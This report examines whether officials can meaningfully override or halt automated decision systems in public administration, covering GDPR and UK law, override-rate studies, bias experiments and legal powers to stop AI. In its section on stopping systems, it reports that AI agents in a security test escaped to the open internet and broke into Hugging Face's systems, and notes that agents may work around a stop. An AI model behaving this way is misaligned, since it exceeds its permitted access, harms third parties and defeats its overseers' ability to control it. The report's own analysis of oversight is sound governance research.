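Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, and public bodies mostly rely on the last. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention and contest it, as Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*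 explains. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

A public body can avoid Article 22 by involving a person, so it matters what counts as involvement. European regulators require more than token involvement. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reads SCHUFA, an EU Court of Justice judgment on a credit score, as requiring that the person have real discretion. Under the Dutch regulator's guidance, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. Article 22 itself may change, since a bill to amend the GDPR was awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

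In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. A benefits office may now automate significant decisions if it informs applicants, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and gives them access to a person. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain harder to automate because they need either explicit consent or a ground such as legal authorisation combined with a substantial public interest. Disability benefits are therefore less suited to automation than heating grants.

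The safeguards apply only if a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act gives little guidance on what that means, except that anyone judging it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can settle particular cases by regulation, and the ICO, the data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government innovation office, points out that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a duty under data protection law. LOTI wants the review to be timely, meaningful and competent.

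The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The rules on full automation don't apply to their decisions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An override button that nobody presses would probably meet this test, though it shouldn't meet the ordinary one, which depends on a person's actual involvement.

California finalised rules in September 2025 that let consumers appeal significant automated decisions and request human review, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025) reports. Consumers can also opt out of some automated decisions beforehand, with some exceptions. Businesses must comply by January 2027. The rules don't bind public agencies, so someone denied benefits by a state office can't use them to appeal.

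### What an official needs to use a veto

An official can have the legal power to override a decision and still be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

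The Polish advisers lacked nearly everything they needed to use a veto: information, time, competence, secure authority and freedom from punishment. A supplier cannot provide all of this, since no software contract can make a manager tolerate disagreement. The tender can require features that help, but the office has to provide the other conditions itself. Several of the items below adapt the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight.

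| What the official needs | What the tender can require | What the office must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information the system lacks | The reviewer can see the original documents and the data the system used, and can add new evidence before deciding | Let reviewers phone applicants |
| Time | No recommendation takes effect before a reviewer decides, and the system assigns each reviewer at most 18 cases a day | Employ enough reviewers |
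| Competence | The supplier provides 50 cases that the system got wrong in testing, and new ones after each update | Regularly test reviewers on cases without the system's recommendation |
| Legal power | An override takes effect when the reviewer confirms it, without the supplier's approval | State the power in the job description and delegate it formally |
| No penalty | Overriding takes no more steps than accepting, and line managers see override figures only for whole teams | Keep override counts out of staff appraisals |

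Information matters most, because a reviewer who has only the system's file can do little more than repeat its work. In the burst-pipe case, the reviewer needs either the insurer's letter or a telephone. The EDPS suggests that operators could record their own decision before they see the system's, at least when the decision isn't urgent. This protects them against automation bias, the tendency to accept an answer because a computer produced it. It also shows the office how often operators and the system disagree.

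The limit of 18 cases a day is based on six hours of reviewing at 20 minutes per case. One reviewer can handle 360 cases over 20 working days, so the 1,500 cases that the system refers each month need at least five reviewers. If only three are at work, the limit creates a visible backlog, whereas without it they would probably rush approvals and nobody would notice. The office should be able to change the limit, since a claim from a self-employed builder may take an hour, but the contract should require the system to log every change.

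Training reviewers on the system's real errors is better than warning them in general terms that it makes mistakes. According to the EDPS, research has found that exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. An update can make this training obsolete. If the old version misread foster carers' allowances and the new one misreads student loans, reviewers trained on the old version will look for the wrong mistake.

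In 2020, Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A benefits reviewer could be in a similar position if the software lets them click "override" but only their manager has the legal authority to award the benefit.

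The risk of punishment is the hardest condition to address in a tender. An official who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the system, while one who overrides a correct recommendation can cite only their own judgement. The EDPS wrote in 2025 that operators can exercise their power only if they don't fear consequences for overriding. Yet its 2026 checklist mentions protection from reprisals only for officials who halt the whole system, which few will ever do. Officials override single decisions every day and need the same protection when they do.

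The checklist also has organisations record and analyse every override. They need those records to find faults in the system, but a manager could use them to single out the reviewer who disagrees with it most often. Removing the names would go too far, because the office must be able to catch someone who awards benefits to friends. A sensible compromise is to give auditors the names and line managers only the totals.

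### Overrides with strings attached

Suppose reviewers may override denials but not awards. A reviewer who spots an obviously forged payslip then has to let the money go out. This arrangement may still make sense because, at the earlier costs of £1,000 for a wrong denial and £250 for a wrong award, most of the harm comes from wrong denials, which reviewers can correct. But an award can also be too small, so the rule should let reviewers raise the amount too. Someone else then has to deal with overpayments, preferably before the applicant has spent the money.

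Some officials can override an automated decision only to make the outcome more lenient, and UK law treats this arrangement differently depending on who uses it. The police rules count a decision as significant only if its effects are adverse, so an officer with this limited power may still have power over every significant decision. The general rules cover any legal effect, good or bad. Under them, an award in which no person has a meaningful part is a solely automated decision even if the applicant is happy with it, and the office owes the applicant the usual safeguards.

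Another restriction is to make reviewers justify every override but not their acceptances. They can still replace any output, so this meets the definition of an override, but disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Mulligan and Bamberger describe judges who faced the same imbalance because they had to explain departures from a risk score. The EDPS also mentions that operators may have to explain a rejection. There are good reasons to require this, since the supplier learns what went wrong and the applicant may be entitled to reasons.

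The office can get those benefits without discouraging overrides by requiring a short reason for every decision. Suppose reviewers override 10% of their 1,500 monthly cases and spend ten minutes justifying each override, for a total of 25 hours. Spending one minute on a reason for each of the 1,500 decisions would take the same time, but would give reviewers no incentive to agree with the system. One minute is too short for a careful legal argument, so reviewers would still need longer for a complicated denial, whether or not they agreed with the system.

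### When the system chooses which cases the official sees

An official can't veto an output that never reaches them. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of a recruitment tool that scores 500 CVs overnight and presents a manager with a shortlist of ten. The manager can reject any of the ten but has no practical power over the 490 rejections. Many employers seem not to notice this. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers and concluded that many who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions.

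The UK Home Office used an algorithm to sort visa applications. When campaigners challenged it in court, the department replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". According to *When is a decision automated?*, the Home Office stopped using it in August 2020, before the court could hear the case, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

Whether ranking cases amounts to deciding them depends on what happens to the lowest-ranked ones. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps prioritise active claims rated it Level I, so the directive in force at the time required no direct human involvement. That seems reasonable if an officer eventually reads every claim and the delay is short. If the lowest-ranked claims wait for months, or officers spend three minutes on them instead of 20, the ranking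 has become part of the decision. A tender can therefore treat the ranking as a separate output that officials can see and change, and require the system to report how long the lowest-ranked cases wait.

The benefits office has the same problem with the 8,500 claims that its system decides alone. It could hold each letter for two days and let reviewers pull any of them, but they would have no time to use this veto and no reason to open one file rather than another. Reviewing 100 of these claims at random would take 33 hours and find about four of the 330 errors. That would help the office monitor the system but do almost nothing for the other applicants.

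Applicants are better placed to spot many of the mistakes. The office could send them each proposed denial as a draft, with the main reason in plain language and ten days to object. A reviewer would then decide every case in which the applicant objects. The applicant with the burst pipe would see the £2,000 listed as income and could send in the insurer's letter before losing any money. Some applicants won't read the draft, so the contract should also specify what happens when nobody replies.

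## Evidence on how officials use a veto

Officials who can overrule the software may still rarely do it. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that officials replace with another decision. On its own, it can't show whether they replace the right ones.

### Override rates in deployed systems

A Polish algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups using 24 pieces of data about each person. It placed about two thirds of them in the second group, which received the most help, and around 30% in the third, which local offices had little to offer. *Poland*, AlgorithmWatch's history of the scheme, cites early statistics showing that officials overrode the algorithm in just under 1 in 100 cases.

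*Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the software used to profile job seekers failed basic methodological standards. The data on job seekers were unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their own prior assumptions. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Clerks still accepted about 99% of the results, mostly for lack of time and partly for fear of their supervisors. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, likewise found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shape oversight, whereas earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits.

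The 1% override rate may not capture all the influence clerks had on the results. They had to match each job seeker's answers to fixed lists, such as a list of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. A clerk who wanted to put someone in a different group could have picked a different obstacle, and this would not have been counted as an override.

In Spain, police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Women with the lowest scores get an occasional discreet check, while those with the highest get an alarm button. Officers can raise a score they think is too low. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives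 the same figure. It is unclear whether the auditors measured the rate themselves, so it may be more than a decade old.

About 8% of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14% of those rated at "low" risk reported being harmed again, according to Spanish Interior Ministry figures cited in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024). These figures don't show how many of the cases an officer should have caught, because if the software correctly gives 100 women a 14% chance of further harm, about 14 of them will still suffer it. Judging the officers would require knowing how often they had a warning sign that the score left out. The figures also raise the question of whether "low" is a sensible word for a risk of one in seven.

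American judges defer much less. Pretrial risk scores estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the research on these scores and reports that judges follow them to widely differing degrees, so a single override rate would not be very informative. The studies found that the scores reduced jailing much less than reformers had expected, or not at all. Frequent overriding wasn't a sign of better decisions either. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

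### The share of errors that officials catch

Officials may rarely override a system because its recommendations are good, because they defer to it, or because they are overloaded. The benefits office can tell these explanations apart only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

The office's reviewers see the 1,500 cases a month in which the system's confidence is lowest. In the office's calibration test, 18% of the recommendations in such cases were wrong, which would be 270 a month. Suppose the reviewers override 150 recommendations a month, or 10%. Every recommendation is either to grant or to deny, so overriding a correct one produces a wrong decision.

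| What the reviewers override | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly errors | 140 | 10 | 140 |
| Errors about half the time | 80 | 70 | 260 |
| Cases picked at random | 27 | 123 | 366 |

The override rate is the same in every row, but the first team halves the number of wrong decisions and the last team does worse than having no reviewers.

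Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override (the catch rate), and f the share of right outputs that they override. Then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Reviewers reduce errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × f. In the first row, c is 52% and f is 0.8%.

The override rate limits the catch rate. Reviewers who override 150 recommendations can correct at most 150 of the 270 errors, or 56%. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of all profiles corrected at most one error in ten.

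The office can also use the ceiling to check its own assumptions. It set its confidence cut-off at 0.88 on the assumption that reviewers get only 4% of cases wrong, or 60 a month. To reduce 270 errors to 60, reviewers must override at least 210 recommendations, or 14%. If the logged override rate is 10%, either the system is making fewer mistakes than it did in the test or the reviewers are making more than the office believes.

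### A software fault in Allegheny County

Field studies rarely reveal which outputs were wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, nearly made this possible. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the child would be reported again or removed from home. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18, the screen marked the report as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

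The fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff did in 11,802 cases.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory and declined the rest, despite the extra step this required. They investigated 57% of those marked only because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% if the proper score was higher and about 30% otherwise. They investigated reports that should have been mandatory about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. They mostly failed to correct scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

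The officials took the software into account. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have produced, and it may still be right about the child. Some children with a false mandatory mark still needed a visit, so the share of false marks that staff overrode, 43%, isn't a true measure of how well they caught mistakes. Outcomes after investigation suggest that staff had noticed real danger. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The study is retrospective, though, and most of the faulty scores were only slightly off.

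The working conditions probably helped. Staff had the details of the call and could open the county's own records, which still contained the correct data. They had also learned the job before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether recruits who have always worked with a score would do as well, a question every office will face as its older staff leave.

The same paper describes a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced inconsistent recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too low. A single catch rate would hide this difference, so the benefits office should count wrong denials and wrong awards separately.

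### Advice that fits what people already believe

Much of the worry about vetoes concerns automation bias. People may also show selective adherence, following advice that matches their beliefs and rejecting advice that doesn't.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and for the influence of stereotypes in Dutch experiments published in 2023. In the first, 605 people judged a teacher's performance after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. In the second, 904 people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

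Those participants were members of the public. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, and the researchers suggest that this had made officials more alert to bias. If so, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal.

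In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that advises on police work. The officers responded selectively, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Officers like these may well stop the software from making a mistake they recognise, but are unlikely to stop one they would have made themselves.

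An officer's agreement with the software is weak evidence that the software influenced the decision, because the officer might have gone to the recommended street anyway. To measure influence, an experiment needs a group that decides without the software.

### What happens when the advice is biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre included such a group in a larger experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

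About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic, biased one. Without any system, they favoured women. The fair system removed that preference, while the generic system shifted choices towards men and Germans. Participants disregarded most of the advice, but its bias still affected the results because small shifts in the same direction add up over thousands of choices.

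In the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, bankers and recruiters would have earned more by following the AI system's recommendations. Bankers who used the generic system got back 110 units on a loan of 100, but its recommendations would have returned 120. Recruiters picked people who solved 60 sums, while the system's picks solved 65. The system's advantage may be overstated, because the paper acknowledges that the team kept no separate test set, so the system was advising on the same pool of applicants from which it had learned.

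Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the system were no more likely than others to have followed it, and users of the biased system rated it as fair as users of the fair system rated theirs. An authority therefore can't find out whether its override works by surveying its staff.

The conference paper concludes that people followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. But the participants' preferences affected their choices about as strongly when they had no system, so they may have been choosing as they would have anyway rather than adhering selectively to the system. The experiment is better evidence that a human reviewer adds their own bias to the outcome, even when the software is fair.

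Two other recent experiments found that people follow biased advice much more often. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one at the University of Washington, in which 528 participants repeatedly chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and based the amount of bias on their earlier study of three common systems. Participants favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) presents this maximum as the general rate.

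In the other experiment, reported in *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people acted as hiring managers using a system that favoured either men or women. They followed the system in 70% of the decisions between candidates with comparable qualifications, and only eight noticed the bias.

The 55% and 90% figures are compatible because the experiments posed different kinds of choices. When candidates are equally qualified, a participant has no particular reason to reject the advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the applicants also differed in education, income and interview score, so participants had other grounds for choosing. A public office that awards small grants to similar community projects faces many near-ties. A biased system could determine most of the results there, even if officials reliably overrule it in clear cases.

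Newer work therefore confirms only part of the earlier findings. People don't defer to computers in all situations, but they can be very deferential when nothing in the case gives them a reason to disagree.

### Why the field and the laboratory disagree

Polish clerks overrode 1% of outputs, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment went against nearly half of the strongest recommendations. An experiment of this kind probably overstates how freely officials would disagree at work, because the professionals had no queue of people waiting and no supervisor who might later question an override.

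The study by Gaudeul and colleagues may also understate how useful professionals' disagreement with software can be, because the researchers deliberately gave both the same facts about each applicant. The professionals could differ from the software only in how they weighed those facts, and the software weighed them better. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, had a phone call and records that could contradict the score. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that people can provide the oversight that such policies promise, but the Allegheny staff sometimes did, under conditions that few offices offer.

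Allegheny and Poland both gave officials a formal power to disagree. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to approve some of the overrides, but staff still declined a third of the mandatory investigations. Asking a supervisor may protect an official because the supervisor then shares the responsibility, whereas the Polish clerks feared that their supervisors would blame them afterwards.

### Changes to what the official sees

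A software contract can't do much about a supervisor's temper, but it can specify what the screen shows. Explanations are an obvious addition, but the evidence for them is poor. In the Dutch police experiment, they had no effect on trust. Kuhl and Bush tested counterfactual explanations, which tell the user what would have to be different about a candidate for the recommendation to change. They found that the explanations replaced one bias with another. When participants later made more choices without the system, those who had seen no explanations leaned the same way as the system, while those who had seen explanations leaned the opposite way.

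The Allegheny software showed only a score, with no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that a list of the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, because someone would have seen the zeros. Staff who saw the list might also have decided that they didn't need to open the records themselves. A current language model can write a full page of fluent reasons for a wrong denial, which would be a much stronger temptation to skip the records. None of the experiments described here tested how officials respond to such reasons.

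In the Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and traits. That is a modest gain, and participants took the test just before the task. An office would need to know whether the effect still holds six months later.

Officials could also record their own decision before seeing the system's, as the EDPS suggests. At a minute per case, this would take the benefits office's reviewers 25 hours a month. The office would then know how often reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation and whether those changes were for the better, which it can't learn from an ordinary override log. This should also make it harder to approve a file without reading it, although a reviewer in a hurry could still enter "deny" without doing so.

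Displaying the system's confidence would help reviewers in this office less than it would help an official who sees every case, provided the scores are well calibrated. A display can show reviewers where to look, but reviewers here mostly see cases that scored below 90%, and these all need a careful reading. In the calibration test, the system got 16% of its recommendations wrong between 70% and 90% confidence and 22% wrong below 70%.

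The office could test any of these ideas on its own staff by planting errors. It could take 200 old files with known answers, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them with real cases over three months. Half would go to reviewers who record their own decision before seeing the recommendation, and half to reviewers who see it at once. If recording a decision first raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, the office would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 20 minutes a file, the test would take about 67 hours of reviewing time.

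The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, such as a foster carer's allowance misread as wages. The office also needs to include some old files with correct recommendations, or reviewers who override everything will do well on the test. The contract should require the supplier's software to accept planted files that reviewers can't tell from live ones, and to keep any resulting letter from reaching a real applicant.

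## The authority to halt a whole system

The benefits office can plant errors to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, but only in the cases the system passes to them. When a fault affects the 8,500 claims a month that the system decides alone, someone has to stop the system, or at least the faulty part.

### Four questions about a stop

Lawmakers tend to call this power a kill switch, which makes it sound like a piece of equipment. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that stopping a dangerous machine depends at least as much on the rules around the switch. He asks four things about any such arrangement:

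- what people can interrupt, how fast, and with what side effects;
- who may order the stop, and over whose objection;
- what evidence is enough;
- whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

An escalator is the simplest case, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the stop button, but people can still fail to press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

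A chemical plant is harder to stop. Cutting the power mid-reaction can cause a leak or explosion, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order. The plant also shuts down automatically when a sensor reading crosses a set limit.

On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the driver gets an alert but the brakes stay off. The driver can then stop at once or keep going until the train reaches a station. This is sensible but can go wrong if passengers get no response. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, people in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

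The hardest case is an AI agent, a program that uses a model to take actions such as sending emails or making payments. Perez lists six places to interrupt one: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If only the model is stopped, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received, and no halt can recall a payment already sent. An agent may also work around a stop. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test reached the open internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew the source.

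Stopping a system can itself cause harm. In July 2013, a fire broke out in the locomotive of an oil train parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. Firefighters shut off the locomotive's fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway instructed. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the engineer had not set enough hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town, derailed and killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train after it stops.

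### What the benefits office can stop

Shutting down the benefits system can itself cause harm, as with the chemical plant but not the escalator, because applicants depend on it for money. The office has several options short of switching everything off.

| What the office stops | What continues | Who pays for the stop |
|---|---|---|
| All use of the system | Reviewers decide up to 1,500 claims a month by hand | Up to 8,500 applicants a month, who get no decision |
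| Automatic decisions | The system makes recommendations, and reviewers decide 1,500 claims | The same 8,500 applicants |
| Automatic denials | The system still sends awards | Mostly people whom the system would have denied |
| Claims from one group, such as foster carers | All other decisions | About 100 foster carers a month |

The order of the steps matters too. If the office stops new decisions but doesn't hold the letters already queued for mailing, those letters still go out. If the same software renews monthly payments, switching it off could stop payments to thousands of people whose claims nobody doubts. A sensible sequence is to hold the outgoing letters, stop the faulty function, save the logs, and then tell applicants and any other agency that relies on the decisions.

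A reviewer, the manager, the supplier, the model developer or a regulator could order a halt, and some of them can do so without asking the office. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored full access only on 1 July. An office whose supplier resold Fable 5 would have lost its system for about 12 working days. Although nobody had found fault with any of the claims, 5,100 would have gone undecided, at 425 automatic decisions a day.

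Evidence that a system is going wrong tends to be split between people who may not have the authority to halt it. A call handler might hear from ten angry foster carers in a week, while an engineer at the supplier knows that the last update changed how the software reads income.

### What the rules require

Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21, US federal agencies must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact system if it performs inadequately and keep it out of use until it complies with the memo. If the agency cannot properly mitigate the risk, it must stop using the system. Agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to document minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals, and must "safely discontinue" any use that falls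 short.

The memo places these duties on the agency and does not name the official who has to order the halt. It tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of a system, and encourages them to choose people accountable for the programme's results. These people know the work well, but they also have the most to lose from a halt. For example, a benefits director with targets for processing times will be reluctant to switch off the software that meets them. An independent reviewer within the agency must examine the impact assessment first, but the memo gives the reviewer no power to block the system.

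Each agency's Chief AI Officer oversees compliance and can waive the minimum practices for a particular system, but may not delegate the power to do so. A waiver needs a written finding that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is easier for a poorly prepared agency to argue, because an agency that has dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand depends more on the system than one that kept them. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which makes it harder to be strict.

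The officer must recertify each waiver every year and can revoke it at any time. Agencies must report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publish a summary of each, or state publicly that they have none. The summaries let outsiders see which systems run without the full safeguards, but the memo does not require agencies to publish how often they halt a system.

**In the European Union**, Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build this in, as with the override in the same article, and the duty applies to benefits systems from 2 December 2027.

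The Act does not define a safe state. Stopping a factory robot can make it safe, but stopping a benefits system leaves applicants without payment while they wait for a decision. For this office, a safe state probably means that existing payments continue, no new denial takes effect, and new applicants learn that their claims are pending. The contract would have to specify this.

Article 26(5) requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to suspend use if it has "reason to consider" that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. The office must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. The threshold is fairly low, since the office needs a reason, not proof. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and that the deployer has no independent means of finding the risks. The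 objection is weaker for a benefits system than for a complicated agent, because the office can decide a sample of claims again and compare the results.

The Act does not specify who inside the office orders the suspension or what must happen before the suspension ends. National authorities can order the responsible firm or public body to fix, withdraw or recall a risky system, but they can't stop it themselves. They can allow up to 15 working days for compliance, during which the benefits system would decide another 6,375 claims on its own.

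Korea and Vietnam give public authorities more direct powers. The head of any central government agency in Korea can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Few wrong benefit decisions would meet the imminent-harm test. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies require a suspension when necessary.

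Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding duty or power to stop something, and only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws described here provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a halt, what records they must preserve, or when the system may restart.

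The count of seven understates the existing law. Thirteen of the forty are similar American statutes on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company policies. Perez left out laws that govern existing activities in which people now use AI, such as driving. He also left out M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to stop using AI that doesn't comply. But M-25-21 has much the same gaps, since it allows a restart only once the AI complies and doesn't specify who certifies that.

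### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 version to develop his categories. He then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using his own judgement and a set of rules he registered before applying them to the full set.

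AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents. Of the other 1,213, 972 (80%) involved no stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by its developer or another private body | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical mechanism inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

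In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, somebody could have stopped it. For the other 632, Perez attributed the failure to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. But where the harm was physical, technology was lacking in 51 of 64 cases.

The 80% figure is not the failure rate of attempts to stop harmful AI, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a halt that prevents harm rarely makes the news. Many of the incidents involve deepfakes and other published content, which pose a different problem from a government system that makes decisions every day. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete, so the case of a shopping-centre robot that ran into a child is recorded as having no stop, although the centre took its robots out of service within days.

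Why stops were missing is less certain than the overall count. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. He also set a rule that the models classify harmful AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap. Such cases make up many of the 506, so his finding that authority is usually missing is partly a result of how he defined it.

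His definition of a stop is also broad enough to include stops that came years late. One of the 41 court orders, for example, concerned Robodebt, an Australian benefits scheme.

### Why nobody stopped Robodebt sooner

Robodebt was meant to recover overpayments from people who had received benefits since the 2010–11 financial year. Australia's Department of Human Services developed it, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry, it began as a pilot that year.

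The scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights they were on benefits, so the system calculates an overpayment that never happened. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

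Some officials had doubts before robodebt began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared her reservations but felt pressed for time.

In November of that year, the separate Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the commission found no evidence that this advice had reached Human Services, which was developing the scheme at the time.

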